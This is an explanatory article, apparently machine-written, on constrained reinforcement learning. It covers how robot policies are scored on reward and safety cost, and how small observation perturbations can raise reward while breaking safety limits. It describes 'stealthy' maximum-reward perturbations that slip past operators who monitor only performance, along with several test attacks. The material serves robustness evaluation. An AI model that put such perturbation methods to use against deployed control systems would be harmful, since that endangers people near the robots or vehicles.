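# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies on reward and safety cost under perturbed inputs

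## How does constrained reinforcement learning separate reward from safety cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning also gives the program a separate safety cost each time it breaks a rule, for instance by touching an obstacle or driving too fast. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a fixed limit. Most of the work so far uses simulated robots and vehicles, though the methods are eventually meant for real ones.

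A trained policy gets two scores, a reward for how well it does the task and a safety cost for how often it breaks the rules. Both can change when its inputs are slightly wrong, whether because a sensor reads a little high or because someone has tampered with the readings. They don't have to change together, so a robot can keep earning a high reward while its safety cost rises past the limit.

### States, policies and returns

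Researchers divide a task into episodes, each one attempt from start to finish, and divide each episode into time steps. At every step the world is in some state, which for a simulated car includes its true position, heading and speed. The car's software receives an observation, which in many benchmark tasks is the state written as a list of numbers. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a free suite of simulated robot tasks, uses seven numbers for the body of a small car and 33 for that of the Ant, a four-legged robot. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. Many papers use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, which causes problems only when the two differ.

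The return is the total reward of an episode. Since starting positions and the policy's own choices are partly random, researchers use the expected return, the average over many episodes. Many methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used γ = 0.995 for its robots, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

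A policy has to act before the episode's total reward is known, so training usually includes a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Constrained methods typically train two critics, one for future reward and one for future safety cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard description of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to work that Eitan Altman published in 1998 and 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before.) A CMDP adds a cost function, which assigns each step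 a cost of zero or more, and a cost limit, κ. With R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected episode cost, the problem is:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ κ

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest return, even if an infeasible policy would have a higher return. Liu and colleagues call infeasible policies with higher returns "tempting".

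The cost is usually 1 on a step where the program breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the undiscounted cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps. The designer chooses the limit κ. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this formulation as the standard for safe learning in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with separate reward and cost. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) still state the same objective, with a different letter for the limit, in *TCRL*, a method for training against perturbations that build up over time.

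### Two numbers or one score

The obvious alternative to keeping reward and cost separate is to combine them into a single score, return minus w times cost, and let any ordinary algorithm maximise it. Suppose only two policies exist. Policy A is careful, with a return of 100 and a cost of 2 per episode. Policy B is hasty, with a return of 150 and a cost of 12. The cost limit κ is 5, so only A is safe.

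With a weight of w = 3, A scores 94 and B scores 114, so training produces B. With w = 8, A scores 84 and B scores 54, so training produces A. The two tie at 90 when w = 5, so a designer who wants the safe policy must choose a weight above 5. This threshold is the extra reward B earns per unit of extra cost, (150 − 100) / (12 − 2). It equals the cost limit κ only by coincidence, and would still be 5 if κ were 8. The designer therefore cannot get the weight from the safety requirement, and calculating it in advance would require knowing the returns and costs of policies that training has not found yet.

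One of Ray and colleagues' main objections to a single score is that a desired level of safety cannot be converted into the correct trade-off before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty can prevent the program from learning anything. The required weight also depends on the units of reward, which have nothing to do with safety. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by a constant does not change the best policy but multiplies the required weight by that constant. If the toy returns were in euros, switching to cents would move the tie from 5 to 500.

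Another argument for a limit is that safety requirements generally have a point past which further reducing cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, as Ray and colleagues observe. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a single score keeps rewarding lower cost. If the toy case included a timid policy with a return of 92 and no cost, that policy would score 92 at w = 8, against A's 84. Training would then give up eight points of return for a cost reduction that the safety requirement did not call for.

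For evaluation, the strongest objection to a combined value is that it is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that separate numbers, by contrast, let an operator monitor both task performance and safety. In the toy case with w = 5, A and B both score 90, so if a disturbance turned the careful policy into the hasty one, the episode cost would rise sixfold but the score would stay the same. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which presents a constrained training method, Zhang, Vuong and Ross express the general intuition that unsafe behaviours are "best captured through constraints".

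Combining reward and safety cost into a single score has advantages that this literature tends to understate. It needs one critic instead of two, works with any standard algorithm, and avoids having to keep a changing weight stable. Under the reward hypothesis, a long-standing idea in the field, reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and Liu and colleagues concede that a hand-picked weight "may work in simple problems". When someone knows how to weigh cost against reward, such as the price of mending a scratched floor against the value of an hour's cleaning, a single score can represent exactly what they want. A cost limit of 5, by contrast, treats an average cost of 4.9 as acceptable and 5.1 as a violation, despite the small difference.

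A separate cost function also doesn't solve the problem of deciding what counts as unsafe. Critics of constrained learning say that a designer can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. None of this is a reason to report a single number. Someone who trains on a combined score can still record reward and cost separately, and the tie at 90 in the toy example shows what they lose by not doing so.

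### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Many constrained learners do in fact maximise one combined score at any given moment. They differ from the hand-weighted version in that the weight moves during training. The Lagrangian method, which takes its name from a classical technique for optimisation under constraints, uses the expression

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − κ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of breaking the constraint. Training alternates between two moves. The learner first improves the policy for the current λ. It then measures the cost of the new policy and adjusts the weight:

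new λ = λ + α × (C(π) − κ), or 0 if that is negative

Here α is a step size. The weight goes up if the policy's safety cost exceeds the limit and comes down if it is below the limit. The weight cannot fall below zero, because a negative weight would reward the policy for incurring safety cost.

For the toy policies, L is 100 + 3λ for A and 150 − 7λ for B. The two are equal when 10λ = 50, so the tie is again at λ = 5. Suppose that the learner always picks whichever policy currently scores higher, starts at λ = 0, and uses α = 0.4. (The term λκ is the same for both policies, so the table leaves it out of the scores.)

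| λ | Score of A: 100 − 2λ | Score of B: 150 − 12λ | Policy picked | Cost minus κ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | B | +7 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 | 94.4 | 116.4 | B | +7 | 5.6 |
| 5.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 | A | −3 | 4.4 |
| 4.4 | 91.2 | 97.2 | B | +7 | 7.2 |
| 7.2 | 85.6 | 63.6 | A | −3 | 6.0 |
| 6.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 | A | −3 | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 90.4 | 92.4 | B | +7 | 7.6 |

The weight never settles and instead falls into a cycle of ten updates between 4.0 and 7.6, in which the learner picks A seven times and B three times. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 5, but neither policy has a cost of 5, and B is far over the limit. A smaller α narrows the swings in λ, but the learner keeps switching between the two policies because A is better at every weight above 5 and B at every weight below it.

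A steady solution requires choosing between the policies at random at the start of each episode, with probability 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The expected cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5, which equals the cost limit. The expected return is 115, which is 15 more than A's return and equals the value of L for both policies at λ = 5. This is the best mixture within the limit, but no fixed λ selects it uniquely. Maximising L selects A when λ is above 5 and B when λ is below 5, and at 5 every mixture gives the same value.

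Real policies are networks that change gradually, and their oscillation comes mainly from delay. In control engineering terms, Stooke and colleagues explain, the standard update is an integral controller because it adds up past violations, and such controllers tend to overshoot. The weight keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The policy then becomes overcautious, the weight shrinks, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues saw this oscillation, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks.

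Their remedy is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which sets the weight using the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess, and any recent rise in cost. The proportional term reacts at once and damps the swings, while the derivative term raises the weight as the cost rises toward the limit, before it gets there. Speeding up the ordinary update also steadied the cost in their experiments, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the return fell.

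Gronauer found that the strength of oscillation around the limit depended on the optimiser used for the multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists this oscillation as a serious issue in 2026, alongside newer controllers meant to reduce it.

### PPO-Lagrangian

The constrained learner that matters most for work on perturbed inputs is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the policy's average in that situation, lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, and clips the change so that one batch of experience cannot move the policy far. The measure of "better than average" is the advantage. PPO-Lagrangian computes one advantage for reward and another for cost, and gives PPO the combination

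reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

Suppose an action brings 20 more reward and 3 more cost than average. When the cost weight λ is 5, the combined score is 20 − (5 × 3) = 5, so training makes the action more likely. When λ is 7, the score is 20 − (7 × 3) = −1, so training makes it less likely. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause very large changes in the network. They train separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly, which would keep changing the combined score that a single critic had to predict.

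Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on clean inputs in 18 Safety Gym tasks, with three training runs on each, and expressed the results relative to plain PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over the cost limit to 2.6 per cent of plain PPO's but kept only 24 per cent of the return. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, kept 78 per cent of the return, but its excess cost was 59 per cent of plain PPO's. Staying within the limit meant giving up much of the reward in these tasks.

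Liu and colleagues took the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian as their base method when they began testing constrained policies on corrupted observations.

### What a satisfied limit promises

A policy that satisfies C(π) ≤ κ satisfies it on average over episodes. The 70/30 mixture of A and B is feasible by this definition, but 30% of its episodes cost 12, more than twice the limit. Liu and colleagues note that under their own theory, too, a single episode may well exceed κ. In their measurements on one drone task with a limit of 5, the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies had a mean episode cost of 4.55 without perturbations, with a standard deviation of 6.58. Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large around that mean is possible only if some results exceeded the limit.

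Stricter promises exist. Ray and colleagues list several that fit into the CMDP framework:

- A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some value.
- A constraint on the conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst tenth.
- A per-state constraint limits the expected cost in every single state.

Even in the toy case, limiting how often an episode's cost exceeds 5 is much stricter than limiting the average cost to 5. If A always costs 2 and B always costs 12, allowing at most one episode in ten to exceed 5 cuts B's share from 30 per cent to 10 and the best return from 115 to 105. The experiments on perturbed inputs still mostly constrain the average, and the main costs they report are also averages.

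The promise of safety also applies only to finished policies. Gronauer measures safety only at the end of training, reasoning that a designer can let a simulated robot crash any number of times before transferring the policy to a real one. None of the algorithms he tested avoided violations throughout training, and all had difficulty staying within the limit consistently across random starts and settings.

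The average cost C(π) is calculated over a particular set of inputs. Training ordinarily gives the policy accurate observations, so the bound C(π) ≤ κ applies only to the policy acting on those observations. When the observations are perturbed, the policy's actions change, so the robot is in effect controlled by a different policy whose cost was not measured during training.

### Perturbed observations and the ε-ball

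An observation perturbation replaces the true list of numbers s with a slightly different list ν(s) before the policy receives it. The policy then chooses its action based on ν(s), but the simulator still uses s and the chosen action to compute the next state, reward and cost. The perturbation can therefore affect the car's motion, reward and cost only through the policy's actions.

Suppose a car's policy has learned to drive just below a speed limit of 1.00. The car is moving at 0.99, but the corrupted reading is 0.94. The policy speeds up, as it should at 0.94, and the true speed rises to 1.04. The car incurs a cost on this step, and its reward rises because it has covered more ground.

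Without some restriction the exercise would be trivial, since a policy that receives pure nonsense will naturally behave badly. Researchers therefore confine the perturbed observation to a small neighbourhood of the true one, the ε-ball:

B(s) = all observations s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the radius of the ball. The bars denote a measure of distance, which in the experiments of Liu and colleagues is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an observation (0.30, −0.10, 0.72) and ε = 0.05, the first number may lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, the second from −0.15 to −0.05 and the third from 0.67 to 0.77. The "ball" is therefore a box, and all coordinates may be wrong by the full amount at once. A new perturbation can occur at every time step. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for their simulated cars and to 0.025 for drones and Ants. They chose the larger value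 for the cars because those tasks are simpler and easier to train. The physical size of a 0.05 error depends on the unit of each coordinate.

### The Run and Circle tasks

Much of the evidence on reward and cost under perturbation comes from two tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, each of them available with several robots.

In the Run task, a robot travels down a corridor between two boundary lines. Its reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to a distant target, so moving toward the target faster increases the reward. It incurs a cost of 1 on each step it is outside the corridor and a cost of 1 on each step it exceeds a speed limit specific to that robot. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues give, doing both on the same step incurs a cost of 2. The robot can pass through the boundaries unobstructed because they are not physical.

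In the Circle task, a robot earns more reward the faster it moves around the centre of a large circle and the closer it stays to the circle's edge. The safe zone is a strip between two parallel lines, narrower than the circle. A robot that follows the circle leaves the strip on both sides in every lap and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside. To avoid this cost, the robot has to stay within the strip and accept a lower reward.

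Cost limits and episode lengths vary between papers. By default, Gronauer allows a cost of 25 per episode, and car episodes last up to 500 steps. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 5 for all their robots. Their episodes in the Run task last 200 steps for the car and 100 for the drone, while those in the Circle task last 300 steps for every robot. Without discounting, a limit of 5 lets the car break one rule on 2.5 per cent of its steps in the Run task, and lets each robot do so on 1.7 per cent in the Circle task. A raw cost of 20 would therefore be within Gronauer's limit but four times the limit set by Liu and colleagues.

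Reward and safety conflict to different degrees in the car's Circle and Run tasks. Gronauer compared constrained methods with an algorithm trained without regard for cost. On Circle, the unconstrained policy incurred 5.5 times the cost limit, and the best constrained policy earned 76 per cent of the unconstrained policy's return. On Run, the unconstrained policy incurred 19.4 times the limit, and the best constrained policies earned 23 per cent of its return.

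## Why can a policy stay rewarding while becoming unsafe?

Suppose a car earns its speed as reward at every step and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed of 1.5. An episode lasts 300 steps, and the cost limit κ is 5. The policy holds the speed reading at 1.48 throughout, so with an accurate sensor it earns a return of 300 × 1.48 = 444 with zero cost. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, the policy still holds the reading at 1.48, but the true speed is 1.53. The return rises to 459 and the cost rises to 300, sixty times the limit.

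| Sensor error | True speed | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too high | 1.43 | 429 | 0 |
| None | 1.48 | 444 | 0 |
| 0.02 too low | 1.50 | 450 | 0 |
| 0.05 too low | 1.53 | 459 | 300 |

The return moves smoothly with the error, so an error of 0.05 changes it by only 3.4 per cent. The cost depends on which side of 1.5 the car is on, so it stays at 0 until the error passes 0.02 and then jumps to 300. An operator who watched only the return would see a slight improvement.

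The direction of the error also matters, because a high reading makes the car slower and safer, while a low reading makes it faster and eventually unsafe. Liu and colleagues argue that this link between extra reward and danger extends beyond speeding. Under certain conditions, any perturbation that raises an optimal policy's return must push its cost over the limit.

### Tempting policies always break the limit

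The optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest return. Liu and colleagues define a tempting policy as any policy with a higher return than the optimal policy.

A tempting policy is defined only by its return, so we need to prove that it is unsafe. The optimal policy π* has the highest return of any feasible policy. A tempting policy T has R(T) > R(π*), so it cannot be feasible, and its cost C(T) must exceed the limit κ. However, an unsafe policy is not always tempting. For example, a car that spins on the spot outside its safe zone breaks the limit but earns almost no reward.

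A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy, which depends on the cost limit as well as the task. In the earlier example, policy B (return 150, cost 12) was tempting beside policy A (return 100, cost 2) because the limit was 5. With a limit of 12, B would be the optimal policy and no policy would be tempting. Liu and colleagues exclude problems without a tempting policy, and the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains why: a designer could ignore the cost, maximise reward and still get a safe policy. Liu and colleagues add that a limit above the largest cost of a single step guarantees this. That condition is too weak, because κ limits the total cost. In the speed example, the largest cost of a step is 1, but only a limit of 300 or more would make every policy feasible.

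Nobody knows the return of the truly optimal policy in the benchmark tasks, so we can only infer that these tasks are tempting. Gronauer's results for the car support this inference, since the unconstrained policy earned the most reward and exceeded the cost limit on both Run and Circle.

Later papers have built on the idea of temptation more than they have disputed it. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply it to offline learning, where a program learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. They take the best return among recorded episodes with a cost of at most κ and subtract the best return among those with a cost of at least κ. With one recorded episode each of A and B, the difference is 100 − 150 = −50. A negative difference means that a learner that only maximizes reward will probably exceed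 the limit. When the difference was large and positive, they found that standard offline algorithms could be safe and earn high rewards without any constraint. They warn that a few lucky episodes can distort the measure, and that it cannot rank different tasks by difficulty.

*FAWAC* (2024), another offline method, calls datasets "tempting" when they consist mostly of high-reward, unsafe episodes. Its variant for such data focuses on lowering the cost instead of explicitly optimising reward. It assumes that the recorded behaviour already gets at least as much reward as the best safe policy.

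### An optimal policy uses the whole cost limit

Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Policies A and B show how the proof works. Suppose someone proposes A as the optimal policy, although its cost of 2 leaves 3 units of the limit unused. B is tempting, so a designer can try to use up those 3 units by following B in some episodes. The right share of episodes is

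α = (κ − C(A)) / (C(B) − C(A)) = (5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.3

This is the 70/30 mixture from the Lagrangian example, which chooses between A and B by tossing a weighted coin once at the start of each episode. It just meets the limit and has a higher return than A (115 versus 100), so A was not optimal.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If a feasible policy's expected cost is below the limit, we can mix in a small share of a tempting policy without exceeding the limit, and this raises the return because the tempting policy earns more. An optimal policy's expected cost must therefore equal the limit, so any perturbation that increases that cost breaks the limit.

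The proof depends on the coin toss, because if the designer had to choose either A or B for every episode, A would be the best feasible policy and its cost would be 2. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow policies that remember the result of a coin toss for a whole episode. Random choice is normal in this field. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes, following Altman, that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves, for a sensor-scheduling problem, that a single random draw at the start is enough. With one binding constraint, the draw needs to choose between at most two deterministic policies.

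Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to mix two policies without remembering a coin flip when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the shares of two policies gives the shares of a third policy that chooses its action at random in each state, so the third policy's return and cost are the averages of the first two policies' returns and costs.

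A neural network might not be able to represent that third policy. Fan and colleagues show that the boundary result holds for networks that can attain the exact optimum, but they do not claim it for others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the coin is often unnecessary, because in most environments the achievable pairs of return and cost form a connected set. So if one policy has a cost below κ and another has a cost above it, some policy has a cost of exactly κ. But that policy is not necessarily the best one, since its return could be lower than that of a policy whose cost is below κ.

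### Why extra reward makes an optimal policy unsafe

The result about rewarding perturbations depends only on the fact that tempting policies exceed the cost limit and that a perturbed policy can be treated as a policy in its own right. It does not depend on the coin or the boundary.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that a fixed policy π and a fixed perturbation ν together form another policy, written π∘ν, because they map true states to actions. This combined policy therefore has its own return and cost.

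Let π* be optimal and suppose that ν raises its return, so that R(π*∘ν) > R(π*). Then π*∘ν is tempting by definition, and since every tempting policy breaks the limit, C(π*∘ν) > κ. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a tester can make a constrained policy unsafe with a maximum-reward (MR) perturbation, which chooses the readings that lead to the highest predicted reward.

In the speed example, suppose that the car has a top speed of 2 and can change speed instantly. The best safe policy drives at 1.5 for 295 steps and at 2 for the other five, for a return of 442.5 + 10 = 452.5 and a cost of 5. If the car regulates its speed using a sensor that reads 0.001 too low, it drives at 1.501 for those 295 steps. The return rises to about 452.8 and the cost to 300. An optimal policy that operates exactly at a threshold can therefore fail under an arbitrarily small error.

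The theorem guarantees only that the cost will exceed κ, not by how much. In this example, we can calculate the minimum cost. Each step above 1.5 adds at most 0.5 to the return, so the car needs at least 18 such steps to earn 459. With the sensor reading 0.05 too low, it took 300. More generally, if mixing is possible and some policy costs less than κ, the cost must exceed κ by at least the rise in return above the best safe return, divided by the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. Here the multiplier is 0.5, so the excess is at least 6.5 / 0.5 = 13. The actual excess is far larger because the faulty sensor makes the car speed by a tiny amount on every step, which adds very little reward per unsafe step.

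Several conditions limit the result:

- The problem must be tempting. If no policy earns more than π*, no perturbation can raise its return.
- The perturbation budget ε must be large enough for some allowed reading to raise the return. A policy that stops at red lights might need a large error before it takes red for green, and smaller errors would do nothing.
- The combination π*∘ν must belong to the set of policies over which π* is optimal. If π* is only the best policy that a certain small network can represent, the combination may lie outside that set, and it could then be both better and safe.
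- The perturbation must change only the observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) separates this setting from the robust Markov decision process, in which the world itself behaves differently. If the road became shorter or the wind turned, the best safe return would change too, and a policy might earn more without any extra risk.

The original policy must also be optimal, and this is the condition that trained policies are least likely to meet.

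### What the argument predicts for trained policies

The ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues tested had clean costs of 0, 0.16, 1.3, 1.32, 4.47 and 4.55 across six tasks, against a limit of 5. If the boundary result applies to these tasks, optimal policies would have reached that limit. The two highest costs are close to it, but the other four are less than half of it. Fan and colleagues also say that standard gradient-based methods "often settle in the feasible interior", meaning below the limit.

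For a policy that is safe but not optimal, the argument gives a weaker prediction. A perturbation can raise the policy's return up to the best safe return without breaking the cost limit, but any higher return breaks it. Policy A has a return of 100 and the best safe mixture has 115, a gap of 15. A disturbance that made A behave like B in 20 per cent of episodes would give a return of 110 and a cost of 4, which is still safe. At 40 per cent, the return would be 120 and the cost 6, which breaks the limit. In the speed example the gap is 8.5, which is why a reading 0.02 too low raised the return from 444 to 450 with no safety cost.

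Fan and colleagues work out when unused cost represents a missed gain of this kind. It depends on whether small changes to the current policy that raise its cost also raise its reward, and at what rate. If they do, the policy can use part of its unused cost to increase its return and still remain safe. A has 3 unused units and gains 5 points of return for each, which accounts for the full 15. If they do not, using more cost near the current policy adds no return, and the amount left unused is little guide to how far the policy is from optimal.

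In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a perturbation raised the return within such a gap. On the car's Run task, policies trained on maximum-cost (MC) perturbations, which aim to raise the predicted cost, had a clean return of 506. Under MR perturbations their return rose to 549, with a mean cost of only 0.02. This is consistent with the theorem because ordinary policies had earned 561 on the same task at a clean cost of 0.16, so the best safe return was at least about 561 and 549 was too low to be tempting.

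The ordinary policies went far over the limit under MR perturbations in all six tasks. The theorem does not fully explain this, because the policies were not optimal and because the return fell instead of rising in two of the tasks, Circle with the car and Circle with the drone. A policy can also become unsafe because it operates close to a threshold, whether or not it gains extra reward.

A clean cost near zero does not show how close a policy is to that threshold. Cars that hold speeds of 1.48 and 1.20 both have a cost of 0, but their margins are 0.02 and 0.30. If the sensor read 0.05 too low, only the slower car would stay under the speed limit. Holding 1.45 would be just slow enough to allow for that error, and would reduce the faster car's return from 444 to 435, or about 2 per cent.

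Ordinary constrained training does little to make the car give up that 2 per cent. Every increase in speed up to 1.5 brings more reward and no cost, so training pushes the policy towards that threshold. Policies that choose actions partly at random should stay somewhat below it, since their randomness would otherwise carry them over. But the size of that margin depends on the randomness in the policy, not on the errors the sensor might make.

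### Same action, high return, safe cost

People may call a policy robust for three different properties under perturbation. Its action may stay the same, its return may stay high, or its cost may stay under the limit. The cases below use the invented car with κ = 5. A return counts as high if it is at least 400, about 90 per cent of the original 444. In two of the cases, the policy ignores its speed reading and sets a fixed throttle.

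| Case | Same action as with an accurate sensor? | High return? | Cost within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed throttle giving a speed of 1.40, any sensor error | Yes | Yes (420) | Yes (0) |
| Fixed throttle giving a speed of 1.60, any sensor error | Yes | Yes (480) | No (300) |
| Policy holds reading at 1.48, sensor 0.02 too low | No | Yes (450) | Yes (0) |
| Policy holds reading at 1.48, sensor 0.05 too low | No | Yes (459) | No (300) |
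| Policy holds reading at 1.48, sensor 0.48 too high | No | No (300) | Yes (0) |

If a policy chooses every action with the same probability for the perturbed reading as for the true one, its episodes have the same probabilities as before, so its return and cost do not change. A high return stays high, but the policy is safe under perturbation only if it was safe to begin with. For example, the car with its throttle fixed for a speed of 1.60 behaves the same whether or not its readings are perturbed, and it is unsafe in both cases.

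A policy can have a high return and a safe cost even when the perturbation changes its actions. When the policy's speed reading is 0.02 too low, it doesn't slow down at a true speed of 1.50, as it would with an accurate reading, yet its return is high and its cost is zero. The last two rows show that neither a high return nor a safe cost implies the other.

Similar actions give much weaker assurance than identical ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the return falls by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.995, the constant is about 79,600 times the largest one-step reward, while the discounted return can be at most 200 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.25 percentage points. The real loss may be far smaller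 than the bound, but a designer cannot infer a high return from similar actions alone. Cost can be even more sensitive when it jumps at a threshold, as it does for the car.

A return above the best safe return implies that the policy has broken the safety limit, so an unexplained improvement may be a warning sign. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count a perturbation as "stealthy" if it leaves the return the same or raises it. They reason that operators usually set an alarm for poor performance and would struggle to define suspiciously good performance. Arriving early may not make a self-driving car look faulty the way arriving late does. They also point out that speed and distance to the goal are easy to monitor, whereas a safety signal may not appear until the car hits something. An operator who knew the best safe return could also set an alarm for returns above it, but that number is generally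 unknown for real tasks.

### Why reward-only tests can miss the danger

Zhang and colleagues studied the same kind of perturbation before Liu and colleagues did, but without a separate cost. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, an imagined adversary picks each reading from an allowed set to make the policy's return as low as possible. Safety was part of their motivation, and their opening example is a car that drives into a wall because of an error in its GPS position. But their framework accounts for a crash only through the reward the car loses.

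Testing with an adversary that minimises return works when danger and lost reward go together. In the speed example, they go in opposite directions. With sensor errors of up to 0.05 either way, this adversary makes the sensor read high, so the car slows to 1.43, earns 429 and incurs no cost. A tester would record a worst-case loss of 3.4 per cent and no violations, and would never try the low reading that puts the car over the limit on all 300 steps. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the car's Run task, where minimising reward cut the ordinary policy's return from 561 to 497 while its cost stayed at zero.

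Making a policy insensitive to its inputs can reduce its reward. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state problem in which an adversary misreports the state and reduces the normally optimal policy's return to zero. A policy that acts at random in every state keeps its return because it ignores what it observes, but it earns less than the optimal policy when the observations are accurate. They also prove that when the adversary adapts to each policy, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. The optimal policy in the temptation argument is therefore the best one for accurate inputs, but may be a poor choice for perturbed ones.

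In more recent work on safety constraints, Xu and colleagues argue that reward-only methods do not transfer directly, because a policy that pursues reward aggressively may break its safety constraints, especially under attack. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), which studies disturbances to the environment instead of the observations, notes that the worst disturbance for reward need not be the worst for the constraint. An adversary that optimizes one combined score may therefore miss the worst case for one of them.

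In the speed example, the weight in such a score determines whether the adversary exposes the violation. The adversary minimises return minus w times cost, and can choose between a sensor that reads 0.05 too high and one that reads 0.05 too low. The high reading gives a score of 429 and the low reading gives 459 − 300w. The adversary therefore picks the high reading if w is below 0.1, which makes the car appear safe, and the low reading if w is above 0.1, which exposes the violation.

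## How are the test perturbations chosen?

An evaluator can try only some of the infinitely many wrong readings in the ε-ball at each step, and the choice can determine whether a policy appears safe. Liu and colleagues tested their ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies on the car's Run task with several kinds of perturbation, all with ε = 0.05 and a cost limit of 5. The mean episode cost was 0.04 under maximum action difference (MAD) perturbations, 16.66 under random noise and 184 under maximum-reward (MR) perturbations. An evaluator who tried only MAD would have passed these policies, even though MR perturbations of the same size raised their mean cost to almost 37 times the limit.

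### Random noise

The simplest test adds a random error to every number in the observation:

ν(s) = s + δ, with each coordinate of δ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

The earlier car holds its speed reading at 1.48 under a speed limit of 1.5. If it can change speed instantly and ε is 0.05, it drives too fast whenever the reading is more than 0.02 too low. That happens on 30 per cent of the 300 steps, so the expected cost is 90. If the sensor always reads 0.05 too low, the cost is 300.

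*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version that sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε at random. The car would then speed on half its steps, for a cost of 150. Random tests tend to get weaker as observations get longer, because a harmful error may require many coordinates to be wrong in particular directions. The Ant's body alone takes up 33 numbers, so random signs match any one pattern about once in 8.6 billion steps.

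### Changing the action as much as possible

Zhang and colleagues designed MAD for ordinary reinforcement learning, where it is good at reducing reward. It looks for the reading that changes the policy's action the most:

ν(s) = the s′ in B(s) with the largest D_KL[π(·|s′) ‖ π(·|s)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The policies that Liu and colleagues tested draw each action from a normal distribution in which only the mean depends on the observation. For such a policy, the divergence is the squared difference between the two means in each coordinate, divided by twice that coordinate's variance and summed over coordinates. MAD therefore moves the mean action as far as it can by this measure, regardless of direction.

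For the car, readings that are 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low both shift the speed by 0.05, so they score the same under MAD, even though only the low reading is dangerous.

The cost may not rise even when MAD badly disrupts the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that losing reward can keep the robot away from danger, as it can with perturbations that minimise reward. On the car's Run task, MAD cut the return from 561 to 501 and left the cost near zero. For the drones, however, MAD raised the mean cost above 40 on both tasks. A low cost under MAD is therefore weak evidence of safety, but MAD can still find serious failures.

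Adaptive MAD (AMAD) is Liu and colleagues' attempt to fix this. It perturbs the reading only in risky states:

ν(s) = the MAD reading if V_c(s) ≥ ξ, and the true reading otherwise

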